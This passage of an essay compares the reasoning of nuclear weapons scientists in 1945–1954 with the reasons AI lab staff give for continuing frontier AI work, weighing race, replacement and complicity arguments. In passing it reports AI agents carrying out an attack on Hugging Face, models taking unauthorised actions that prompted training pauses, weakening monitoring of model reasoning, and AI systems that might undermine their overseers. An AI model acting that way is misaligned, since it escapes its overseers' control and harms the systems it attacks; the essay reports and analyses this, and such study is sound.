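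The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had signed the Franck Report in 1945, but this time he wrote to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of a large programme but could not conclude that the country should not pursue one.

The commissioners were divided too. *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), their memorandum to Truman, records that three of the five, including the chairman, David Lilienthal, and the physicist Henry Smyth, recommended against building the bomb for the time being. Smyth argued that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. The other two commissioners, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about arms control and build the bomb if that failed. Dean objected that a public promise not to build it would give the Soviets a potential monopoly.

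Truman had asked Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence to advise him, and he met them for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. Arneson, who had by then moved to the State Department, later wrote that Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and replied that in that case he had no choice. Truman announced the same day that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. Oppenheimer later testified that the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, had asked him and Conant not to resign or say anything in public. By agreeing, they gave up their two remaining ways of putting pressure on the government.

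### Why the advisers changed their minds

The advisers' technical doubts were justified. In *Status of the Thermonuclear Program*, a report prompted by questions from Oppenheimer's committee, Los Alamos (1950) still could not say whether any hydrogen bomb was "feasible or economically sensible". Fermi himself spent part of that summer at the laboratory helping calculate whether the fuel would burn.

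Early in 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better design. Radiation from an atomic bomb would squeeze a separate package of fusion fuel before igniting it, making the fuel much easier to burn. Oppenheimer and other leading advisers met at Princeton in June and supported building the new design. The first full test, in November 1952, produced an explosion about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

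At his 1954 security hearing, Oppenheimer explained the change by saying that scientists who see something "technically sweet" go ahead with it, and argue about how to use the invention only once it works. He called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing" that made little technical sense, so it had been possible to argue that the country should not want the bomb even if it could have it. He doubted that the committee would have written in the same tone if it had known about the 1951 design.

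Technical sweetness is an odd reason to drop the objections of 1949. A bomb that might be a weapon of genocide is more dangerous if it works. The quality of the design affected whether the project would waste money and scarce materials, but not whether the United States should own such a weapon. An American would not have accepted the same excuse from a Soviet physicist.

Oppenheimer could have given better reasons for changing his position. An easier design was also easier for the Soviet Union to find, so a promise not to build the hydrogen bomb had become riskier. Truman had already made his decision, and the United States was at war in Korea. Fermi's change of position is easier to defend, because he had wanted to seek an agreement first and none had come about, while the majority, which included Oppenheimer, had set no such condition.

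Oppenheimer also tried to soften the majority statement he had signed. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes him telling the hearing that the committee's opposition was not unqualified or permanent. A lawyer then read out the line that "a super bomb should never be produced", and Oppenheimer admitted that the statement opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort.

In the 1970s, Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct. He argued elsewhere that the United States could have waited without serious danger. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, doubted that waiting would have stopped the race. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness. Both could be right, since a delay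 might have been safe for the United States without persuading the Soviet Union to stop.

### Oppenheimer's security hearing

In November 1953, William Borden, who had run the staff of Congress's atomic energy committee during the debate over the hydrogen bomb, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Strauss, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Kenneth Nichols, the officer who had passed Szilard's petition to Groves with advice on how to handle it, was now the commission's general manager and signed the letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's past ties to Communist friends and relatives, but one accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb.

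After a hearing that lasted almost a month, the review board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, citing his conduct over the hydrogen bomb among its reasons. On 29 June 1954, a day before his contract was due to expire, the commissioners voted four to one to uphold the decision, with Smyth dissenting. The majority relied on defects of "character" and on his "associations", both terms from the 1946 Act, and denied that they were punishing him for his advice.

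The denial is hard to accept in full. The commission had reviewed much the same evidence in 1947 and cleared Oppenheimer. The main changes since then were in his advice and the number of his enemies. Even Dean, who had opposed him over the Super, testified to his "complete integrity". Rabi pointed out that the government could have just stopped asking for his advice: "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him". But advisers did not lose their clearance for dissent alone. Rabi had signed the harsher of the two statements and went on to succeed Oppenheimer as chairman of the committee. Oppenheimer also had real weaknesses that his enemies could use, including his admission that he had lied to wartime security officers.

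Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare* calls Oppenheimer's hearing a humiliating show trial. In December 2022, 55 years after his death, the US energy secretary voided the decision because the process had been unfair.

### Why the first campaign worked and the second did not

The scientists of 1945 were arguing about a published bill that anyone could read and debate, while the advisers of 1949 were discussing secret weapons research. The advisers asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement, and the commissioners also told Truman that public discussion was necessary. The public learned of the superbomb mostly by accident, when Senator Johnson, the co-sponsor of the 1945 bill, mentioned it on television. Twelve physicists, including Bethe, called for a pledge never to use the bomb first, but four days after Truman's announcement. The government kept the committee's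 report secret until 1974.

More openness might not have changed the result, because polls in early 1950 showed that most Americans wanted the hydrogen bomb. The timing was also much worse than in 1945, when America had just won the war and had no nuclear rival, so a few months' delay seemed harmless. By late 1949 the Soviet Union had the atomic bomb, the Communists had won in China, and the advisers were asking the country to hold back even though the Soviets might go ahead.

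McMahon, the senator who had sponsored civilian control in 1946, also changed sides and became one of the strongest supporters of the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal and his colleagues told Truman that members of McMahon's committee had come back from Berkeley and Los Alamos enthusiastic for an immediate programme, and that several scientists had become "missionaries" for it. The scientists who wanted the bomb were lobbying Congress, while Oppenheimer's committee mostly kept to its official role.

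The biggest difference was what the scientists asked for. In 1946 a senator could vote for civilian control and still expect the country to build as many atomic bombs as it wanted. In 1949 the advisers asked Truman to give up a weapon that the Soviet Union might build, which was much harder for him to accept than civilian management of the arsenal.

Scientists later helped to limit a weapon, when they had stronger allies. In the late 1960s the US government planned to put nuclear-armed missile interceptors in the suburbs of major cities. Bethe and Richard Garwin, both government advisers, explained in Scientific American how Soviet missiles could get past them. According to von Hippel, Congress paid attention because suburban residents were already protesting, afraid that a warhead might explode by accident near their homes. The Senate approved the first two sites only on the vice-president's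 tie-breaking vote. The United States and the Soviet Union then agreed to limit such defences in a 1972 treaty, and two years later they tightened the limit to one site each.

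## What reasons do AI lab staff give for continuing, and how well do they hold?

The scientists who stayed at Los Alamos after the German threat faded could cite the ongoing world war as a reason. AI lab staff work for private companies in peacetime and can leave whenever they like, so those who think the technology could kill everyone need a better explanation for staying than those scientists did.

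In a thread posted after Jacob Coxon resigned, Anthropic safety researcher Samuel Marks wrote that developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing less responsible companies. He said he does his own job because he hopes his safety research will make extinction less likely. That reason doesn't apply to the work of colleagues who make the models more capable.

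The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained his reasons in much more detail when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic decide what character its Claude models should have. He joined even though he puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's whole future in double digits, and thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic plays an important part in that.

### The race argument

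The race argument is that if one lab stops, a less responsible rival will build powerful AI first. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, calls developing a technology the company considers so dangerous "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than developers who care less about safety. In a passage that TechSpot quotes, Coxon described the same belief more critically, writing that Anthropic's staff "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

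These rivals are real, unlike the German bomb project, as their public model releases show. But a company that enters a race to stop reckless competitors also gives them one more competitor to beat. Oliver Habryka raised this problem when he explained why he was closing a shared office for AI safety researchers, in a passage quoted by the critic Remmelt Ellen in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024). Habryka did not think Anthropic's plan was doomed, but he thought it depended on trusting the company's leaders. Without that trust, he argued, its supporters were only "adding another player to an AI arms race".

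Carlsmith replies that he feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. Frontier companies can do useful things that others can't, such as showing how to test for danger or sharing credible evidence of it, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do them, though he is less sure of this than he would like. His comparison is hard to check, because nobody knows how fast the other labs would have moved without Anthropic competing with them. The same problem affects the claim that Anthropic has pulled its rivals into a "race to the top" on safety. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that rival labs may have adopted similar safety frameworks because they all faced the same pressure from regulators.

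Even if the argument is sound, it is a better reason to keep up with a careless rival than to pull ahead of one. In June 2026 the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed that, to slow down self-improving AI, the lab with the best model should not use it for frontier research but should let everyone else use it (quoted in Willison 2026). He complained that Anthropic, which he considered the leader at the time, was doing the opposite. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself, and he is wrong that his proposal would stop the frontier from advancing, since a rival could use the best model to build a better one. But he is right that the leader can slow down somewhat without losing its lead.

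Anthropic does not seem willing to use that room alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus that the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. He concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators in but will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself. In the prospectus, Anthropic also warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A lab racing for customers and a lab racing to keep AI out of careless hands would do much the same things on an ordinary day, so staff may find it hard to tell which race they are in.

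Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, offers a version of the argument that depends less on trusting one company. He writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the strongest case for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against dangerous AI built by others. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and defenders have only a short time to use the best ones to secure critical infrastructure. This reason is more specific than beating a competitor, but it supports giving today's models to defenders more than it supports hurrying to train the next ones. OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, so a lab that builds defences can also be a source of the danger. Pachocki himself warns against letting the need for defence "become an excuse for recklessness".

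Many people who use the race argument have asked for a way out of the race, which suggests that they make the argument sincerely. Pachocki and several of Anthropic's co-founders signed the July 2026 letter calling for tools to slow AI development, according to Fortune (2026).

### Access to the most capable models

Safety researchers often say they have to work at a lab because nobody can study how the most capable models misbehave without access to them. Pachocki's account gives this some support. He writes that OpenAI's progress on alignment has been closely tied to general progress in AI, and cites monitoring models' written reasoning as an example. OpenAI's tests on its newest models suggest that this kind of monitoring is becoming less reliable, and outsiders could hardly have discovered that first.

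Remmelt thinks technical safety researchers at the big labs do more harm than good. He doubts that anyone can invent a general way to contain models while other engineers keep making them more complex and connecting them to more of the world. Methods for inspecting and aligning models also help the company sell them, and research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. Managers can move safety researchers to other work. A visible safety team also helps a lab recruit idealistic engineers and reassure politicians, so a researcher who achieves nothing may still be useful to the company.

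In the comments on the post, Derek Shiller replied that it was far from obvious that safety research at big companies is only ceremonial. He added that even a ceremonial job might be worth having, because someone in it could track what the lab was doing, leave a record of internal concerns and have lunch every day with capability researchers, who would probably take the danger more seriously as a result. Remmelt answered that this would persuade him only if some of these people blew the whistle. If they just went on talking to their colleagues, he did not see when they would ever resist: "If not now, when?" Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, disagreed with Remmelt more completely than Shiller did. He thought a job at a lab could be the best step for some people, even a job outside safety.

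Remmelt's doubt that AI can be contained at all would count equally against safety research at a university, so it is not really an objection to working at a lab. His point about commercial use is harder to answer. But Carlsmith makes a good case that someone has to do the safety research even if governments impose a pause, because most pauses would be meant to give researchers time to make AI safe.

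The need for access also justifies less than people sometimes claim. Safety researchers need to examine frontier models, but a lab could give outsiders that access. A capability researcher can say that her colleagues need models to study, but they could study existing ones.

### Influence from within

In September 2026, Paul Christiano warned that people could lose control of AI and announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce the risk, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). People who make this choice think they can do more about the danger from inside, where they can argue with decision-makers.

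The lab may change them first. Carlsmith expects his colleagues' opinions to influence him, and he thinks he may become more reluctant to criticise the company in public. He also worries that outsiders may take his joining as a sign that Anthropic is safer than he thinks it is. So he agreed in advance that the company would approve what he writes about his work there, and that he could write freely about everything else as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. If he can't write as much as he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

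Carlsmith did not promise to keep his current opinions, because his new colleagues might be right about some things. This is reasonable, but if he comes to agree with them, it will be hard for him or anyone else to tell whether good arguments or just being around them changed his mind. It helps that he published his views before he joined, since readers can at least see how much they change.

Influence also does little good if the person who has it never risks losing it. Oppenheimer and Conant, for example, kept quiet after Truman approved the hydrogen bomb. An AI researcher who is saving her influence for a more important decision can always find a reason to wait, particularly if, as Remmelt argues, competition keeps pushing the company's internal politics against what she wants.

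### Leaving the problem to stronger models

The labs hope to control superintelligence by having AI systems align their own successors. Marks called this their plan, "insofar as there is a plan".

Carlsmith spent much of a year working out the most promising version of this plan he could, and came away more pessimistic. He calls the plan "nowhere near good enough". In his summary, it is to "get lucky, or to get the AIs to solve the problem for us". Getting lucky would mean that aligning superintelligence doesn't take major scientific advances. Otherwise developers would have to get those advances quickly from AI systems they had little experience with. People would find the systems' work increasingly hard to judge, and the systems might be trying to undermine them. Researchers normally learn from their failures, but here a single serious failure might leave nobody to learn from it.

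On the other side, Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so alignment has improved along with capability at least once. But someone has to check that improvement, and he also reports that OpenAI's main method of checking is getting weaker. He acknowledges that progress on alignment may not stay far enough ahead of progress in intelligence.

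On 6 September 2026 Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved these problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Nine days earlier, according to Nolan, OpenAI had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. OpenAI and Anthropic had also taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, so the warnings seem to have had some effect. But Pachocki didn't specify how long "much longer" was, so nobody can show that OpenAI has exceeded it.

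### The expected benefits

The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at frontier labs for about an hour each, off the record, about what they expect from AI. Almost none of them knew what advice to give an ordinary 17-year-old, because they expected AI to displace so many jobs in the next few years. She told the 80,000 Hours podcast that when she asked why they were building it, the most common answer was probably that the result would be worth it. They looked forward to an end to disease, very cheap goods and a life of leisure. Some of the researchers were her friends and acquaintances, and she gives no numbers, so this is one well-placed observer's impression.

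Carlsmith takes the benefits seriously but does not think they currently justify the risk of developing superintelligence. Rough arithmetic suggests that the disagreement depends on how large the risk is and how much a delay would reduce it. About 60 million people die each year, so a year's delay would lead to at most 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented. In a world of 8 billion people, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, without counting future generations. So anyone who puts the risk at 10 percent should accept a year's delay that lowers it to 9 percent. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand would save at most 8 million lives on average by eliminating it, and would be right to find the delay indefensible.

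This assumes that a delay would make AI safer. It might not if careless rivals used the year to catch up, and the benefits argument would then depend on the race argument.

Another objection is that nobody has asked the people who would share the risk. Carlsmith thinks no private company should be in a position to impose a danger like this on every living human. The public may not want what the labs are offering, either. In highlights from the interview that Qureshi published, Sun says that many AI researchers are excited about a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but that the idea is extremely unpopular because most Americans want to work.

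A few influential people in AI told Sun that they did not much mind whether humans stayed in charge. One worried more that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge after superintelligence arrived. Sun doubts that this view is common inside the labs, and some of it may be dark humour. Someone who sincerely thinks AI deserves the future more than people do doesn't need to suppress their conscience to keep working on it. But calling humans "monkeys" when someone mentions the risk to them comes close to what Bandura called dehumanization.

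### The belief that it is coming anyway

Sun also found a widespread belief that the path of technology is fixed and that somebody will build superintelligence whatever anyone does. People often confuse this with the race argument, in which stopping would make things worse. If superintelligence is inevitable, stopping would make no difference, and staff would not need to show that their own lab is any better than the others.

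The argument that the work will happen anyway may be true of one researcher, whom the lab might replace, but it is much less plausible for all of them together. Sun points out that companies have offered pay packages of $100 million to lure researchers from one another because so few people can do the work. Coxon seems to have had this in mind when he asked his former colleagues whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

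Companies can also make the prediction come true by acting on it. Anthropic treats powerful AI as something that may be coming regardless, and by Mowshowitz's count it has committed to spending roughly 800 billion dollars on computing power.

Carlsmith holds the most defensible version of this belief. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to develop superintelligence is that somebody else might develop it instead, but he considers this a solvable political problem. Governments and companies could agree to hold back until they understand how to develop it safely, and could enforce the agreement. He supports such an agreement and says Anthropic should be ready to take part.

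### Interest, status and pay

Pachocki had a less cheerful version of Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" moment in 2023, when he and a colleague saw the first results that convinced them they could scale up the training of reasoning models. They spent that night at the office, taking in that machines would become meaningfully smarter than people in their lifetime and wondering how to alert everyone. OpenAI went on to develop the models.

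AI labs offer enormous amounts of money, and Sun heard from people who were worried about the risks but thought that if AI was coming anyway they might as well get rich. Many young people in Silicon Valley talk about a "permanent underclass" of everyone who owns no part of an AI company when machines take over the work. This is partly a joke, but Sun has heard it in enough private conversations to believe it affects where people choose to work. A friend doing a PhD at Berkeley told her that about half the friend's cohort had decided to finish early and join AI labs. Status matters too. Among investors and start-up founders, "doomer" has become an insult for anyone who wants to slow down, although Sun thinks this is less true at the labs.

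High pay gives lab staff a reason to distrust their own judgment, though nobody offers it as a justification for endangering the world. Carlsmith is trying to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, and he admits that this won't remove the temptation entirely. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested. That makes him a more credible witness, but neither his departure nor his former colleagues' large salaries show who is right about extinction.

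### Staff who think the danger is small

Many lab staff need none of these reasons because they do not expect a catastrophe. Their view is disputed but defensible. Even Hubinger considers the risk from present models low. The poor record of grand predictions also supports their scepticism. Anthropic acknowledged in a 2023 explanation of its views on safety that almost everyone who had claimed to be working on one of history's biggest developments "has been wrong, often laughably so".

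Coxon complained that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, but his complaint holds only if he is right about the stakes. In Bandura's terms, a sceptic is disregarding the consequences only if she avoids the evidence or disputes it because it is unwelcome. That does not describe an engineer who has read about the Hugging Face attack, thinks better security would have prevented it and can describe a test result that would worry her. People who believe the stakes are high can also be suspected of believing what suits them, since it is flattering to think that your work will decide the fate of humanity.

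### How divided work blurs responsibility

Coxon worked on pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Marks studies how to oversee models, and Carlsmith joined to work on their character. Other teams run the computers, test the models or sell them. A pretraining researcher can assume that the safety teams will catch any serious problem. But executives, not the safety teams, decide whether to train the next model, and they can point to their competitors as a reason to continue. Even if each of them describes the situation accurately, the company can still take a risk that hardly anyone there would have chosen.

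Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he doesn't regard that as decisive. He cares more about whether his own work there does good. This is a sensible standard for many jobs. For example, a doctor can treat prisoners in a jail that she thinks the government should close. But if everyone at a lab judges only their own contribution, nobody judges the lab's overall effect, and good safety work can allow the company to release a more dangerous model. The standard is also much easier for a safety researcher to meet than for someone in Coxon's old job, whose work directly adds capability.

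### What would change their minds

The table applies the same three tests to these reasons as to the Manhattan Project scientists' reasons. The last column lists the mechanism of moral disengagement that each reason would resemble if someone held on to it regardless of the results.

| Reason | What would end the work | What has happened so far | Acceptable from a rival? | If it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
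| A worse rival would win | An enforceable agreement that slows every lab | Many staff have asked for help in slowing down, but their labs are still racing | Only if outsiders can verify that the rival is more careful | Advantageous comparison |
| Safety research needs frontier models | Equal access for outsiders, or a lab that ignores the findings | Monitoring has become less reliable and the work has continued | Yes, for safety research | Moral justification |
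| Influence from within | A long period without changing any decision | Carlsmith named losing his freedom to write as a reason to leave | Yes, if the rival's critics can show results | Displacement of responsibility |
| Stronger models will align their successors | Models getting harder to check faster than they get safer | Pachocki called for slowdowns, and OpenAI was training a stronger model | Doubtful, since few would trust a rival to check its own models | Disregarding consequences |
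| The benefits are worth it | A risk too large for the benefits | Carlsmith thinks the risk is already too large | Yes, since a cure is just as good from another company | Moral justification |
| It is coming anyway | Evidence that a general slowdown would hold | Nobody has tried one | Yes, but it would excuse every lab at once | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Interest, status and pay | Nothing about the danger | Coxon gave up his shares, and others joined for theirs | No | None, because it is a motive and not an excuse |

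The race argument has the advantage of a clear condition for stopping, but the people who hold it can't meet that condition on their own. They also need to explain why their lab is the responsible one. 80,000 Hours once suggested that working faster on capabilities might keep less cautious projects out of the field. Remmelt replied that staff at three competing labs could all use the same argument, and probably did.

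The benefits of AI are a reason for somebody to develop it, but not for a particular lab to hurry to be first if another company's cure for cancer would be just as good.

Carlsmith comes closest to setting a condition for Anthropic to drop out of the race on its own. He thinks there may come a time when it should do so and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it gives away, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. A reader asked him what conditions would make that a good idea.

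## If one researcher refuses, does someone else do the same work?

A researcher who resigns takes less out of the AI race than a company that drops out, because her employer keeps its computers and the rest of its staff. It can also advertise her job the next morning. If someone else will do the work anyway, she may conclude that by refusing she would lose a good job and achieve nothing.

The replacement argument's factual premise is that if a researcher refuses, someone else will do the same work about as well and about as soon. Its moral premise is that doing the work is wrong only if it leads to a worse outcome than refusing would. If both are true, she does nothing wrong by staying. Like the belief that superintelligence is coming anyway, the argument would excuse staff at even the most reckless lab.

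### What leaving changes

For someone who thinks capability work is dangerous, the effect of leaving is the amount of that work that no longer gets done:

Effect of leaving = leaver's contribution − replacement's contribution + cost of delay − moderating influence lost

When a researcher leaves, the lab loses the capability work she would have done. It gains the work her replacement does over the same period, minus the work lost while the job is empty and the newcomer is learning it. It also gains any work she would have slowed or stopped by staying, for example by persuading managers to repeat a safety test. If the gains are larger than the loss, her departure speeds the lab up.

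All the numbers in this table are invented. One hundred units is what an ordinary engineer does in two years.

| | One easily replaced engineer | One scarce specialist | 100 engineers leaving together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaver's contribution | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Replacement's contribution | −95 | −400 | −5,300 |
| Cost of delay | +10 | +150 | +1,400 |
| Moderating influence lost | −5 | −50 | −1,000 |
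| Effect of leaving | 10 | 700 | 5,100 |

The lab loses about ten weeks of one person's work when the engineer leaves. If her replacement were keener and did 110 units of work instead of 95, the result would be −5, and she would have slowed the lab more by staying. The specialist's result is much more robust, since her moderating influence would have to be fifteen times larger to cancel it out.

If the 100 engineers left one at a time over several years, the lab would lose 10 units for each of them, or 1,000 in total. If they leave together, the lab runs out of good candidates to replace them. In this example, it fills 40 jobs with the usual quality of replacement and 30 with people half as productive as the leavers, and 30 jobs stay empty. Each newcomer takes twice as long to become useful, because fewer experienced colleagues are there to train them. The lab also loses twice as much moderating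 influence per person, since fewer worried colleagues remain to make the same arguments. Even so, each departure has about five times the effect it would have had alone.

The formula leaves out what the researcher does after she leaves. If she joins a rival lab, she may do just as much capability work there, and if she moves into safety research, leaving does more good than the table shows. The formula also covers only her own lab. Suppose the lab replaces her with an equally good researcher from a competitor. The competitor may then fill its vacancy from a third company, and so on until some company hires a person from outside frontier AI or leaves a job empty. Her old manager might see no difference, but the industry as a whole has replaced her with someone who is probably less experienced, or with nobody.

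### How scarce are frontier researchers?

The best evidence that top researchers are scarce is how much companies pay them. Companies would hardly offer the $100 million packages that Sun described if the next candidate were nearly as good and much cheaper. But pay can exaggerate differences in ability. A company that expects to earn billions by releasing a model a few weeks earlier might pay far more for someone slightly better, especially if hiring them also weakens a competitor.

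These offers also go to very few people. Sun's account of Berkeley PhD students finishing early to join the labs suggests that entry-level jobs have plenty of candidates. So the replacement argument is probably close to the truth for many new graduates but false for the researchers companies compete hardest to hire. One of those researchers would contradict herself if she asked for an exceptional salary because so few people can do her job and also claimed that anyone could replace her.

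AI systems now write much of the code at frontier labs, which probably makes ordinary engineers easier to replace. If an engineer's colleagues could use coding models to cover nearly all her work from the day she left, the replacement's contribution in the example might rise to 98 and the loss from delay might fall to 1. The effect of leaving would then be −2. Automation could make researchers who decide which experiments to run harder to replace, because each of them can direct more work than before. But this advantage lasts only while they choose experiments better than models do. Staff who are saving the threat of resignation for a later crisis may have much less leverage by then.

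### Does it matter who does the work?

Even if a replacement is certain, the moral premise may be false. In *Against Utilitarianism*, an extract from a 1973 book, the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. George is in poor health, and his small children are suffering from the strain on the family. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and the job will go to someone without George's scruples who will probably push the research harder.

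In the formula, the replacement would contribute more than George. Utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most overall well-being, therefore implies that George should take the job. Williams disagreed, arguing that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, whereas under utilitarianism George is just as responsible for anything he fails to prevent another chemist from doing. Opposing chemical weapons may also be one of the commitments George has built his life around. If he has to drop it whenever other people's plans change the calculation, his actions no longer express his own convictions, which Williams called an attack on his integrity.

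Williams accepted that other considerations can outweigh integrity. In his other example, a soldier will kill twenty prisoners unless a traveller called Jim shoots one of them, which would save the other nineteen. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot. An AI researcher who believes her presence makes extinction less likely could say her position is closer to Jim's than to George's. But unlike Jim, who knows exactly whom he would save, she is relying on a forecast about her own influence.

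The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, was more sympathetic to the utilitarian side. He thought that anyone who judges acts by their consequences would find it hard to refute the weapons scientist's excuse that someone else would do the job, even though a hired killer could use the same excuse. He didn't think it helped to ask, as some people do, what would happen if everyone took such jobs. A fair version of that question has to include that an equally qualified person would take the job if the scientist refused. This version usually gives the same answer as asking about the scientist alone.

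Glover also criticised the idea that a person should refuse to take part in evil, whatever happens as a result. He named it the Solzhenitsyn principle after the Russian writer, who said that the lie might come into the world, "but not through me". Glover objected that people who follow this principle avoid doing wrong themselves, but others will probably suffer for it. He could admire the character of someone who refused and still think the decision was a mistake.

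Glover still did not advise scientists to take weapons jobs. He thought the excuse usually overlooks side effects. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, which the other applicants may not care about. Colleagues who respect him may think less of weapons work once he has turned it down on principle. He can also campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who takes the job intending to work as slowly as possible has to deceive people every day, and Glover doubted that such a scientist could keep the habit of deceit out of the rest of his life.

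Some side effects build on themselves. When people stop buying a currency, confidence in it falls, so more people stop buying it. If one resignation from a lab similarly makes another more likely, the effect of leaving could be closer to the last column of the table than to the first. But Glover accepted that side effects do not always settle the matter. A little-known scientist with a large family and no other prospects might influence nobody by refusing.

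Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's essay, describes a further problem he discussed. If people generally believed they could do seemingly wrong things whenever it made no difference, they would use bad versions of the argument to rationalize terrible behaviour. Lab staff therefore have good reason to be suspicious of the argument, even if it is sometimes sound, because the person using it usually also wants to keep the job.

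### Harm that people cause together

Much of the work at a lab is also divided so finely that one person's part can seem too small to matter. Glover responded to this argument with a story in which 100 bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes a single bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. This answers the claim that "my part is tiny" but not the claim that "someone else would do it", because if a bandit in the story refused, his beans would stay in the bowls.

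In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit showed why dividing up credit or blame can mislead people about what to do. Suppose four people on a platform can lift 100 trapped miners to safety, and four others are ready to do it without you. You could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten people alone. If you join, your share of the rescue is 20 lives, which sounds better than ten. But the miners will survive either way, so you should save the ten. Now suppose only three others are available. Without you all 100 miners will die, so you should join them even if you could save 50 people elsewhere. An easily replaced engineer is like the fifth rescuer and a scarce specialist is like the fourth, except that they are contributing to a danger instead of a rescue.

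Parfit thought that looking only at the difference each person makes could also lead to mistakes. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot would have killed him, neither shooter changed whether he died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit's solution was that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

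The case of the two killers does not fit the replacement argument perfectly, because both killers fire, whereas a researcher's replacement does nothing while she keeps the job. Parfit identified the people who together cause a harm as the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. If a lab could replace its entire staff, the current staff alone would not be such a group. If it couldn't, they could stop the work by leaving together, and the lab's ability to fill any single vacancy would not excuse them.

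Parfit (1988) later rejected his earlier claim, writing in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do*, "I now believe that the mistake was mine." He argued that individuals make decisions and groups do not, so it is enough to ask what each person should do. For a consequentialist, that means adding up the possible effects of an act, each multiplied by its probability. Other philosophers still defend a version of his original position, for example in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*.

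AI staff rarely know for certain that someone will replace them if they refuse. A researcher who is 90 percent sure of an equally good replacement still has a 10 percent chance of removing her whole contribution by refusing. Parfit argued in 1984 that nuclear engineers should not ignore even a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. For anyone who thinks extinction is a real possibility, a probable replacement is therefore a much weaker reason to keep working than a certain one.

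Other philosophers think that responsibility does not depend on making a difference. Pauer-Studer (2018) discusses Christopher Kutz's Complicity Principle, under which people are accountable for a wrong they intentionally take part in, "independently of the actual difference I make". On this view, being replaceable is no excuse. But the principle applies only if the group is doing something wrong or harmful, and staff who think their lab does more good than harm will deny that it is. The principle might also apply to a safety researcher who knowingly helps a reckless company succeed, even if her own work makes its models less dangerous. Her accountability is a reason to leave, but it may not outweigh the good she could do by staying.

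### What people do when others will act anyway

The best experimental evidence comes from *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020). The researchers offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, a choice between receiving 10 euros and saving the life of a healthy mouse. Before choosing, participants watched a video of mice being killed with gas. They learned only afterwards that the mice in the experiment were left over from breeding for animal research and that laboratories would normally have killed them all.

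Some participants decided alone whether to take money in exchange for one mouse's death, and 46.0 percent took it. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if even one member took the money. In the groups, 58.6 percent took it, including at least one person in every group, so all of their mice died. From the participants' choices and beliefs, Falk and colleagues estimated that only about 9 percent would have killed eight mice if deciding alone.

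The difference between 46.0 and 58.6 percent is not very strong evidence, with a p-value of 0.04, but Falk and colleagues found a similar difference when they repeated the experiment with a charity for children with cancer. Participants could keep 10 euros or give the charity 15, and in groups, one selfish choice destroyed the group's entire donation of 120 euros. Of those deciding alone, 39.7 percent kept the money, compared with 58.3 percent in groups. When the groups learned the result and chose again, the selfish share rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while it hardly changed among people who repeated the choice alone.

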